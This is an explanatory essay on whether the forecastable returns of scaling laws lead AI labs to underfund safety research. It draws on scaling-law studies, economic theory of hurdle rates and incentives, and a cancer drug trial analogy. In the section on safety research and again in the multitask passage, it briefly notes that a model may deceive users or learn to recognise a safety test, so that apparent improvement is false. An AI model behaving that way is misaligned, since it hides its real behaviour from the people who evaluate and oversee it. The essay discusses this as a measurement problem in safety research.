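# Why predictable returns to scaling may crowd out safety research inside AI labs

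## Scaling laws, safety research and how a lab divides its compute

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main expense is compute, the computing power they use to train, study and run models, measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. A lab can use compute to make its next model more capable (capability research), to make its models less likely to cause harm (safety research), or to answer paying customers' requests.

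Since 2020 labs have had fairly reliable formulas, known as scaling laws, for forecasting how far a model's error will fall when they train it with more compute. Nobody has a comparable formula for safety research. This may affect budgets, because a manager can more easily justify a very large expense when it comes with a forecast. It is unclear whether labs behave this way, or how much the effect matters compared with other pressures on safety budgets, such as competition.

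### What a scaling law measures

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its prediction error is called the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce the loss across an enormous body of text.

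Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and plotted the loss against the resources used. The points fell along a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For compute, the fitted formula was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute spent and C₀ is a constant estimated from the data. The formula assumes that developers have plenty of text and pick the best model size for each budget.

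If a lab multiplies its compute by ten, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of roughly 11 percent. A loss of 2.0 would fall to about 1.78, raising the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from about 14 percent to about 17 percent. A second tenfold increase cuts the loss by another 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute. The returns are poor by most standards but steady, and a lab can calculate them before it spends anything.

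No theory guarantees that the formula will hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different training conditions can produce different slopes. Later versions of the formula also include a minimum loss, because no model could predict human text perfectly.

The advice labs drew from the curves soon changed. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. With ten times the budget, a lab would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how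 much the model is adjusted at each step. Developers lower this rate during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so the results they took partway through a run underestimated how effective training on less text could be.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their version by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute that DeepMind had spent on an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. By then, several labs had followed the earlier advice and built oversized models. A well-fitted curve can therefore still lead to an expensive mistake, though comparatively small runs were enough to find and correct this one.

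### How labs plan with the curves

A lab can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it needs to settle the design beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company did this. OpenAI trained small models by the same methods it intended to use for GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted their losses with a power law that levels off at a floor. Shortly after the large run began, and without looking at its partial results, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute budget and accurately predicted the final loss.

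OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to a useful skill, the share of programming problems that GPT-4 would solve on a test called HumanEval. It based the predictions on small models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The test covered one skill that improved predictably with scale, and OpenAI wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

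In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argued that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. A developer can estimate the cost of a model precisely, and where some valuable output improves smoothly as the loss falls, it can estimate the return too. Speculative research, by contrast, requires an open-ended sum for an uncertain result. They therefore expected predictability to make spending on large models easier to justify inside large institutions. They knew the business well, but they did not measure any lab's budget decisions.

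Scaling curves can also give a company reason to stop a project. In one small experiment, researchers asked language models of increasing size to predict how people would rate films. The error fell smoothly with size, but the extrapolated trend matched the best specialised systems only at 800 trillion parameters. A company thinking of building a recommendation service this way could have dropped the idea after a few cheap tests.

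Anthropic has since given this kind of work its own team, Science of Scaling, which studies how to turn compute into more capable models. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, said in an interview for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that the team's experiments have to pass a cost-benefit test, because a result can be interesting but "ultimately less useful to making Claude smarter" (Claude is Anthropic's model). Results that pass go to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. Moskovitz also stressed how hard it is to run a controlled experiment on such systems, and how important it is to know which questions a result leaves unanswered.

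Forecasting has been harder for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. Much of the recent gain in reasoning and in carrying out long tasks comes from this stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a usable curve. (A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip.) They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, and found that it followed an S-shape:

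R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The model begins near a pass rate of R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. It achieves half the possible gain when compute reaches C_mid. B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 1, for example, four times C_mid yields 80 percent of the gain. In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the next 50,000.

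This is a weaker kind of forecast than OpenAI's for GPT-4. It extends a half-finished run, and it works for training recipes that stay stable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that most of its runs covered only the early part of the S-shaped curve, too little to locate the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both matched the observed range well, and which one better predicted later results depended on the run and the benchmark. Pretraining loss helps with forecasting, since *Understanding Reasoning* also found that models with a lower loss consistently performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

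### What the curves do not predict

The loss is an average over a wide range of text, and any one ability is a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on a particular day. Their clearest example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 percent.

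Harms can be just as hard to foresee, because a developer may not know that a model can do something until a user asks for it. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this by giving language models descriptions of criminal defendants and asking whether each would reoffend, a task the models weren't built for. The largest model was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, and it showed similar or worse racial bias. Some harms are easier to predict. In another of their tests, the toxicity of the models' writing rose smoothly with size, so a developer who had thought to measure it could have plotted a scaling curve for it too.

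Later research has only partly closed the gap. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve reliably with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that on other tasks, performance may get worse as models grow, show no trend, or fluctuate too much for a useful forecast. The review also reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance".

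Models with equal loss can differ widely in capability after reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but said it does not measure what the model learns afterwards. According to a summary of his figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which also had about the same loss, scored 127 and 142.5.

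Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the company's loss figures and proposed using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Loss is evidently informative enough to be commercially sensitive, even though it leaves out a lot.

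### Safety research and why its results are harder to forecast

Alignment and interpretability are two fields of safety research that often come up in arguments about lab budgets. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One product of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Interpretability research studies how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. For example, a researcher might search for the components that let a model continue a repeated phrase, then switch them off to see whether the ability disappears.

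Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that scaling does not produce alignment. In remarks published by Contrary Research, he recalled that the group who left OpenAI to found Anthropic believed that models would keep improving with more compute, but that more compute would not determine what a model's values should be.

Capability researchers can forecast the loss because they have an agreed measure and a series of small, cheap models to apply it to. Safety researchers often have neither. A lab can count how often a model deceives people in a test, but a lower count may mean that the model has become more honest or that it has learned to recognise the test. Researchers also have no accepted measure that improves steadily as they understand a model better. Ganguli and colleagues warned that studying harms in small models may not reveal what happens in larger ones.

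The value of safety research is also uncertain because it depends on dangers that may not appear. Moskovitz told Air Street Press that alignment had "gone different from how many safety researchers expected" and that people now felt fairly good about it. He added that nobody knows whether models will cross a capability threshold where the situation suddenly reverses. A research director who accepts both statements would struggle to estimate the value of another year of alignment research.

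Capability research is predictable when it scales up a known method, but much less so when it looks for a better one. Khatri and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning remained "more art than science", and one of their larger gains came from using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent of problems solved. Researchers could not have found that change from a scaling law, but once they had tried it, they could use a curve to tell fairly soon whether it was worth keeping at larger scale. Much safety research lacks both a forecast before the money is spent and a quick way to judge the results afterward, and the lack of quick results may matter as much to a manager as the lack of a forecast.

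### Three uses for the same compute

Capability research includes the large training runs and the many smaller experiments that prepare for them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Safety research also needs compute to train models for experiments, test them for dangerous behaviour and examine their internal workings. Serving customers means running finished models to answer requests, which engineers call inference.

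These uses are harder to separate in a lab's accounts than in theory. Kaplan describes the reinforcement learning stage as teaching a model to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless. The lab has to decide whether a chip-hour spent on it counts as capability work, safety work or both. Serving customers also affects training decisions. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately train some small models on far more text than that. This wastes some training compute but yields a model that is cheaper to run.

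Outsiders can see only part of how a lab divides its compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. The estimate does not include a separate figure for safety. In its *Data Insights*, Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

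Compute is still scarce despite growth on this scale. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year. A lab can rent more chips over time, but on any given day, an hour of compute spent on an interpretability experiment cannot go to a training run or be sold to a customer. A customer pays for the hour almost at once, and the lab can predict what loss a training run will reach. The interpretability team can usually offer only its judgement that the question is worth pursuing.

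## How predictable returns could pull money away from uncertain research

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that adds data and compute to a known recipe can be sure of getting something back, whereas one that pays for research has to hope its researchers come up with something. Sutskever thought this had shaped the whole industry from about 2020 to 2025, when scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and companies all ended up doing much the same thing.

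Sutskever did not think that good ideas usually needed much compute. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, on two GPUs. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64. If that holds generally, a lab could pay for a lot of exploratory research (research whose result, timing and value are hard to forecast) with a small part of its budget. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, but maintained that showing that a new idea works does not require the largest possible scale. He had an interest in this being true, since his company had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5–6 billion a year on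 experiments alone.

Sutskever clarified a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements, though "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His point was about AI research in general. Applying it to safety budgets requires the further claim that when scaling and safety research compete for the same compute, managers choose scaling because its returns are legible (managers can forecast them beforehand and measure them soon afterwards). Safety research then gets less compute than it would if its returns were equally legible.

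The claim that predictable returns pull money away from uncertain research needs defending, because a manager who wants the best return has no obvious reason to prefer a predictable project to an uncertain one that is worth more on average.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has one unit of compute to spend. Spending it on scaling returns 1.3 units of value after one year. Spending it on a safety project has a 10 percent chance of returning 20 units after three years and otherwise returns nothing, for an average of 2 units. To compare the two, the lab discounts later returns at 10 percent a year, which means dividing a return by 1.1 for each year it has to wait.

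| Discount rate | Part of the safety benefit the lab keeps | Scaling is worth | The safety project is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | all | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| 25 percent | all | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 10 percent | half | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| 0 percent | half | 1.30 | 1.00 |

If the safety project has a 10 percent chance of success, a risk-neutral lab (one that cares only about average returns) should choose it, even though the lab will probably get nothing. Uncertainty alone therefore does not bias a risk-neutral lab against research.

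The delay before the safety project pays off can make scaling the better investment. This happens if the discount rate rises above about 24 percent, or if the rate stays at 10 percent but the project takes six years to pay off.

Capture, the part of a project's total benefit that the firm paying for it keeps, can also lead a lab to prefer scaling. If the lab keeps only half the benefit of the safety project, its average return falls to 1, below the 1.3 from scaling, so the lab gains more from scaling at any discount rate of zero or above. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes a general version of this problem. When a firm explores successfully, other firms soon share the results, but the firm bears the costs and risks alone, so each firm may do best by waiting for the others to explore. This problem doesn't depend on predictability, because a lab that kept half the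 benefit would still prefer scaling if the safety project returned exactly 2 every time. Competition between labs, which economists study with race models, is a separate cause.

The example leaves out reinvestment. A lab that reinvested its proceeds in a new training run every year, at the same 30 percent return, would have about 2.2 units after three years, more than the safety project's average of 2. But no scaling law guarantees that the next run will earn the same return.

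More importantly, nobody would know that the chance of success was 10 percent. At a 10 percent discount rate, the safety project needs a chance of about 8 percent to match scaling. A researcher who puts the chance at 10 percent and a manager who puts it at 6 percent would make opposite decisions, and they may have no cheap experiment to settle the disagreement. When returns are hard to predict, the decision depends on whose guess prevails. That guess could be too high as easily as too low, so the argument needs another reason to expect labs to err against safety research.

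### High hurdle rates

Many companies set a hurdle rate, the minimum return they require before they approve a project. In standard theory it should equal the cost of capital, the return that the company's investors and lenders expect. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, compared the two using about 7,000 figures from transcripts of 3,000 firms' calls with financial analysts. Hurdle rates were on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. In the United States the gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, partly because companies left their hurdle rates alone while capital became cheaper. When a firm raised its rate, it invested less the following year, so the rates seem to affect decisions. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, surveyed chief financial officers and found a larger gap, with hurdle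 rates averaging twice the cost of capital.

A high hurdle rate reduces the value of slow projects most. In the example, raising the rate from 10 to 20 percent cuts the value of scaling by about 8 percent and the value of the safety project by about 23 percent. The safety project is still worth slightly more than scaling, at 1.16 against 1.08. So a typical gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital would not reverse this choice, though it could easily reverse a closer one.

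Labs may have good reasons to set an unusually high hurdle rate. Jagannathan and colleagues found that firms with plenty of capital but too few qualified managers or staff appeared to turn down profitable projects to be ready for better ones later. A well-funded lab that is short of compute and experienced researchers is in a similar position, so its high rate might be a sensible response. Gormsen and Huber also found larger gaps at firms with organisational constraints, as well as at firms facing little competition, though the latter does not describe the frontier labs.

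Hurdle rates penalise projects with delayed returns, whatever their purpose. They would discourage a ten-year search for a new way to train models as much as a ten-year search for a way to align them, and would do little harm to safety work that brings returns within months.

### Managers who answer for failures

A company's shareholders may be indifferent to risk while its managers are not, because shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a manager whose one big project fails may lose a promotion. In *Agency Costs and Innovation*, the economist Bengt Holmström (1989) analyzed how this difference affects which projects a company chooses.

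In his model, the company cannot see how hard the manager works, so it ties part of the manager's pay to the project's result. The result also depends on luck, and the manager dislikes having pay depend on luck. Once the company has chosen the best pay scheme it can, the project's value to company and manager together is

μ + 1 / (2k(1 + rkσ²))

Here μ is the average return the project would bring without any effort from the manager, and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much luck affects the result. r measures how much the manager dislikes risk, and k measures how much the manager dislikes effort. The variance matters only if r is positive. A higher variance then lowers the project's value because the company has to weaken the link between pay and results, which makes the manager work less hard.

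Suppose r and k are both 1. A routine project with a μ of 1 and a variance of 0.25 is worth 1.4, while a more uncertain project with a μ of 1.2 and a variance of 4 is worth 1.3. The company would choose the routine project, even though the company itself is risk-neutral and the uncertain project starts from a higher return.

Reputation can have a similar effect without any bonus scheme. Holmström argued that investors cannot observe most of a manager's decisions, so they judge managers by past results. Managers who want to look capable therefore favour projects that produce results early. Even if investors understand this, they expect good early results from everyone, so a manager who chooses a slower project looks worse than the rest. Holmström thought this bias would be stronger in large companies, where managers have more ways to shift resources unseen.

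The manager of the safety project in the example has no results to show for three years, and then a 90 percent chance of failure. The lab could reduce its risk by funding 30 such projects, which would give it about a 96 percent chance of at least one success if their outcomes were independent. But most of the 30 managers would still fail, and they would need to know beforehand that failure would not count against them. Holmström wrote that innovation requires "exceptional tolerance for failure", and that a company then has to monitor the work more closely so that tolerance does not become an excuse for slack. Later economists designed contracts to reward exploration.

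Fear of failure may not always favour scaling. A large training run that goes wrong is expensive and hard to hide, while few people outside a lab would notice a small interpretability project that led nowhere, so a cautious manager might readily approve the small project. The theory applies best to large, slow bets, including those on new capability research.

### Effort that follows what managers can measure

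A lab could also neglect safety research without cutting the safety budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

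The model supports the critics. An employee has limited attention, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. In some cases an employer does best to pay a fixed salary, even when it can measure part of the work well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cited some evidence from electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents when parts of a salesperson's performance were hard to measure.

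A researcher might have to raise a model's score on a programming benchmark and also find out why the model sometimes deceives users. If promotion depends on the score, the researcher will probably spend more time on raising it. The lab's accounts might still list half the researcher's time as safety work. Rewards can distort work within safety research too. A team that has to reduce bad answers on a standard test has less reason to check whether the model has just learned to recognise the test.

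Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that the first employee can have strong incentives and the second a steady salary. This is a reasonable argument for giving safety researchers their own team. But Holmström had noted that someone higher up still has to divide attention between the two kinds of work. A research director whose reputation depends on new models may favour the capability team, just as the researcher favoured the benchmark.

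### Learning from quick results

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) suggested that organisations can drift away from uncertain work simply by learning from experience. He distinguished exploitation (refining what an organisation already does) from exploration (trying new possibilities). He called the returns to exploitation "positive, proximate, and predictable" and those to exploration "uncertain, distant, and often negative".

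Exploitation gives quick and clear results, so an organisation soon gets better at it. This raises the returns, which encourages the organisation to do more of it. Eventually it may be so good at an inferior method that a better one, which it has hardly practised, looks unattractive. For example, during each large training run, a lab's engineers gain experience, improve their tools and collect data for the next forecast. This makes the next run easier to justify, even if nobody at the lab is impatient or afraid of failure.

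Levinthal and March called this the success trap. Managers who frequently change jobs make it worse, since they have little reason to value returns that arrive after they leave. Levinthal and March also described a failure trap, in which an organisation explores too much. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to work poorly at first. An organisation that abandons each idea after an early disappointment may never practise any of them long enough to benefit. A safety team that switched to a new method every year could have this problem, and a larger budget would not solve it.

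Their discussion of rare events gives a reason to expect labs to underestimate safety research in particular. People who work on nuclear safety probably overestimate their precautions because they almost never see a disaster, and scientists probably underestimate the chance of a major discovery because they almost never see one. An AI lab could make both mistakes, coming to trust its precautions after some years without a catastrophe and to doubt its safety research after some years without a breakthrough. If the lab in the example paid for five independent safety projects, there would be a 59 percent chance that all five failed. The lab might then decide that the chance of success was well below 10 percent.

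Levinthal and March reached this conclusion by reasoning and did not test it on real engineers or scientists. Sutskever expects the first mistake to correct itself. He told Patel that AI does not yet feel powerful to the people building it because it makes so many errors, and that companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety once it feels powerful.

March also argued that competition can favour risk-taking. He modelled an organisation competing for first place, with each competitor's performance drawn at random from a bell curve. Only average performance matters against a single rival, but beating many rivals usually takes an exceptional result. An organisation with more variable results then has a better chance of winning, even if its average is somewhat lower. Labs competing to build the best model therefore have a reason to take risks on unusual research. This mainly helps exploratory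 capability research, though, because safety research would benefit only where it also made a model better or easier to sell.

### Three meanings of crowding out

Crowding out happens when one use of a budget leaves another with less than it would otherwise have received. People who say that scaling crowds out safety research may mean that safety research is getting a smaller share of the budget, that it is getting less money, or that labs spend less on it than would be best for society. Each claim can be true without the others.

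Suppose a lab's compute grows from 100 units to 1,000, and the part it uses for safety research grows from 10 units to 50. The safety share has halved, from 10 percent to 5, but safety researchers have five times as much compute. Showing that a lab's safety share is falling would require several years of records that break down its compute by use, using consistent definitions. A falling share need not do any harm. If Sutskever is right that new ideas often need little compute, safety researchers may not need ten times as much just because training runs do.

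A fall in the amount of resources is more serious for the researchers concerned. The evidence would be fewer computing operations, fewer staff or cancelled projects. Chip-hours alone could mislead, since a newer chip does more computation in an hour. It would also make sense to count people and compute separately, because a lab might hire more safety researchers and still give them too little compute to run their experiments.

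The third claim depends on whether the next unit of compute would do more good in safety research than elsewhere, counting the benefits to everyone and not only to the lab. Researchers cannot determine this from budget records. They would have to estimate how much harm the extra safety work would prevent. They might get some indirect evidence from good proposals that labs turned down and outside funders then supported successfully. Safety spending could be too low by this standard even if its share and amount both grew, or about right even if it shrank, for example because the dangers turned out to be smaller than people had feared.

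Even good evidence of crowding out would not show that predictability was the cause. One test would be to compare exploratory capability research, which is uncertain but whose results a lab can sell, with the more measurable kinds of safety work. If labs set budgets by how predictable the returns are, they should be cutting back exploratory capability research too, while safety work with quick, agreed measures keeps its funding. If the main problem is that labs capture too little of the benefit from safety research, exploratory capability research should be well funded and even predictable safety work should struggle to get funding.

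The timing of shifts in compute could also help show whether predictability matters. If it does, labs should have moved compute towards large training runs when their forecasts improved, as they did after 2020. But the scaling laws also gave labs reason to expect much better models from large runs, and that alone would have led a risk-neutral lab to spend more on them.

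## Cancer drug trials: research that takes longer to prove gets less money

It is hard to show that firms neglect slow research, because nobody records the projects they never started. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gets around this problem by studying cancer drugs. Before a company can sell a cancer drug in the United States, it usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year or two, but it needs much longer if most would survive for a decade. The paper therefore uses survival rates to estimate how long a trial would take, even for drugs that nobody has developed.

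They gave the example of two prostate cancer trials, both published in 2011. One tested a treatment for metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body. It followed the typical patient for about 13 months and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It followed the typical patient for nine years and took 18 years in all. A private company paid for the short trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

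### Why a firm might avoid long trials

In Budish and colleagues' model, a firm has invented a drug and must decide whether to pay for trials. A longer trial makes the drug less valuable to both the firm and society, since patients also have to wait. Firms therefore neglect slow research, relative to its value to society, only if delay reduces their return faster than it reduces that value.

Two things can lead drug companies to put less money into research that takes longer to prove. One is short-termism, where a firm discounts future profits more heavily than society would. A firm does this when its hurdle rate, the minimum return it requires from a project, is above its cost of capital. The other is the patent, which in the United States lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies almost always file before trials begin, so each year of testing leaves them one less year of exclusive sales.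 Once the patent expires, other companies can copy the drug, and the original firm's profits fall even though patients still benefit.

Budish and colleagues compared the years of exclusive sales that a firm can expect with the years of use that society can expect, counting later years for less. If the trials end before the patent does, the firm's years as a share of society's are

(1 − δ) / (1 − ηδ) × (η^T − η^P · δ^(P − T))

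T is the length of the trials and P the length of the patent, in years. δ is the weight society gives to a benefit that arrives a year later, allowing for the risk that a better drug replaces this one. η is 1 if the firm is as patient as society and lower if it is short-termist. The table uses δ = 0.95 and, for a short-termist firm, η = 0.95.

| | Share after 3 years of trials | Share after 18 years of trials |
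|---|---|---|
| Patient firm, 20-year patent | 58% | 10% |
| Short-termist firm, patent that never expires | 44% | 20% |
| Short-termist firm, 20-year patent | 36% | 4% |

With a patient firm and a patent that never expired, the share would be 100 percent however long the trials took.

The formula leaves out the drug's chance of success because a lower chance reduces the firm's expected return and society's in the same proportion. Like the risk-neutral lab, the firm has no reason to avoid a project just because it is uncertain. The model also treats delay separately from how much of the research's value the firm can capture. A firm would never pay for a large trial of whether some form of exercise prevents heart disease, even if the trial were quick, because it could not charge people for exercising.

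### What the trial records showed

Budish and colleagues matched a National Cancer Institute register of trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. They sorted both by cancer type and how far the cancer had spread, which gave 201 groups of patients.

Metastatic cancers, which have a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, had nearly 12,000 trials, compared with about 6,000 for localised cancers, which have a survival rate of about 70 percent. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, while more than 17,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, who usually have a poor outlook. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9 percent fewer trials. The economists found a similar pattern when they adjusted for the number of patients and when they compared different stages of the same cancer.

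There could be another explanation, such as early cancers being harder to treat with drugs. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymph system. The FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints (early measurements that stand in for survival) for these cancers. Doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether a treatment is working, without waiting to learn how long patients live. In the economists' sample, 92 percent of approvals for blood cancer drugs relied on a surrogate, compared with 53 percent for other cancer drugs.

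Blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with similar survival rates, and 59 to 78 percent more after adjusting for market size. Other cancers had fewer trials where patients lived longer, but blood cancers did not. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, the two groups had similar numbers of trials. This is good evidence that delay matters, because if blood cancers were just easier to study, the deadliest ones should also have had more trials. Budish and colleagues estimated that shortening the wait by a year would raise research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

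A government that cared only about patients would also prefer quick trials, so the economists compared public and private funding. Where the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials and 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The comparison is weakened by the fact that about half the trials did not list a sponsor. Public agencies may also choose long trials because companies avoid them, in which case the gap between public and private funding would still point to a distortion but would be a poor measure of its size.

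The history of cancer prevention fits this account. The six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer each relied on either a surrogate endpoint or mainly public funding. Makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting for cancers to develop.

### The estimate of life-years lost

Survival rates rose for both mild and deadly blood cancers between 1973 and 2003. For other cancers, most of the gains were among the deadlier ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015). Budish and colleagues used this difference to estimate how many years of life patients had lost because trials took so long.

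They assumed that if trials for other cancers had been equally quick, survival would have improved as it did for blood cancers. Five-year survival in 2003 would then have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In their data, moving a patient from certain death within five years to certain survival added 8.1 years of life, so the improvement would have added about 1.07 years per patient. Across all Americans diagnosed with these other cancers in 2003, the total would have been around 890,000 years of life. If each year is valued at $100,000, the loss was $89 billion.

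The estimate ranges widely, from $7 billion to $172 billion, or roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million years of life. Its main assumption is also strong, since some solid tumours may not respond to extra research as leukaemia did. The estimate measures the harm from long trials, only part of which comes from short-termism and patents, because quicker trials would have helped patients even if no company had favoured short-term returns.

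### Impatience or patents?

Budish and colleagues could not determine how much of the distortion came from patents and how much from drug companies' impatience. Later research has produced better evidence on patents. Gaessler and Wagner (2022), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, studied drugs whose makers lost a patent during development and had to rely on the shorter protection that regulators give to trial data. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, a shorter period of exclusive sales made a drug less likely to reach the market. This supports the patent explanation but does not measure how impatient drug companies are.

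*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a newer study of cancer trials in the least developed countries, disputes the idea that companies avoid cancers with long survival, but it does little to undermine Budish and colleagues' finding. It found that companies mostly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of the four often live a long time. These cancers are also very common and have large markets, whereas Budish and colleagues had adjusted for market size and compared stages within each cancer.

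### Three remedies

Budish and colleagues' first remedy is to develop more surrogate endpoints. This would reduce the effects of both causes and get useful drugs to patients sooner. Surrogate endpoints worked well for heart disease. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors. Companies could then win approval for most of the important heart drugs by showing that the drugs lowered one or the other. No single company had much reason to pay for Framingham, because its competitors would have benefited just as much.

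The second is to subsidise research that is slow to reach the market. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and the firm expects $80 million in profits from the drug, but the drug would be worth $300 million to society. With a subsidy of just over $20 million, the firm would go ahead. Governments may end up paying for trials that companies would have run anyway. Judging by the model, they would waste less on long trials, because fewer of those are profitable without help. A subsidy works whether the firm is worried about its patent or impatient.

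The third remedy is to start the patent clock when a drug goes on sale. A 1984 law already gives some drugs an extra half-year of patent life for each year in trials, up to five years, and the model suggests going further. This remedy has the weakest support. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, acknowledged that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents", though they do bear on surrogates and subsidies. The remedy would also keep prices high for longer and do nothing about short-termism.

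### When a surrogate misleads

Budish and colleagues worked out the benefits of surrogates by assuming one that tracked survival perfectly. They knew that many surrogates do not. For example, levels of the protein PSA tend to be higher in men with more extensive prostate cancer, but the protein does not make the cancer progress, so a drug could lower PSA without helping anyone live longer. A bad surrogate might still attract investment, because it makes trials quicker and approval easier.

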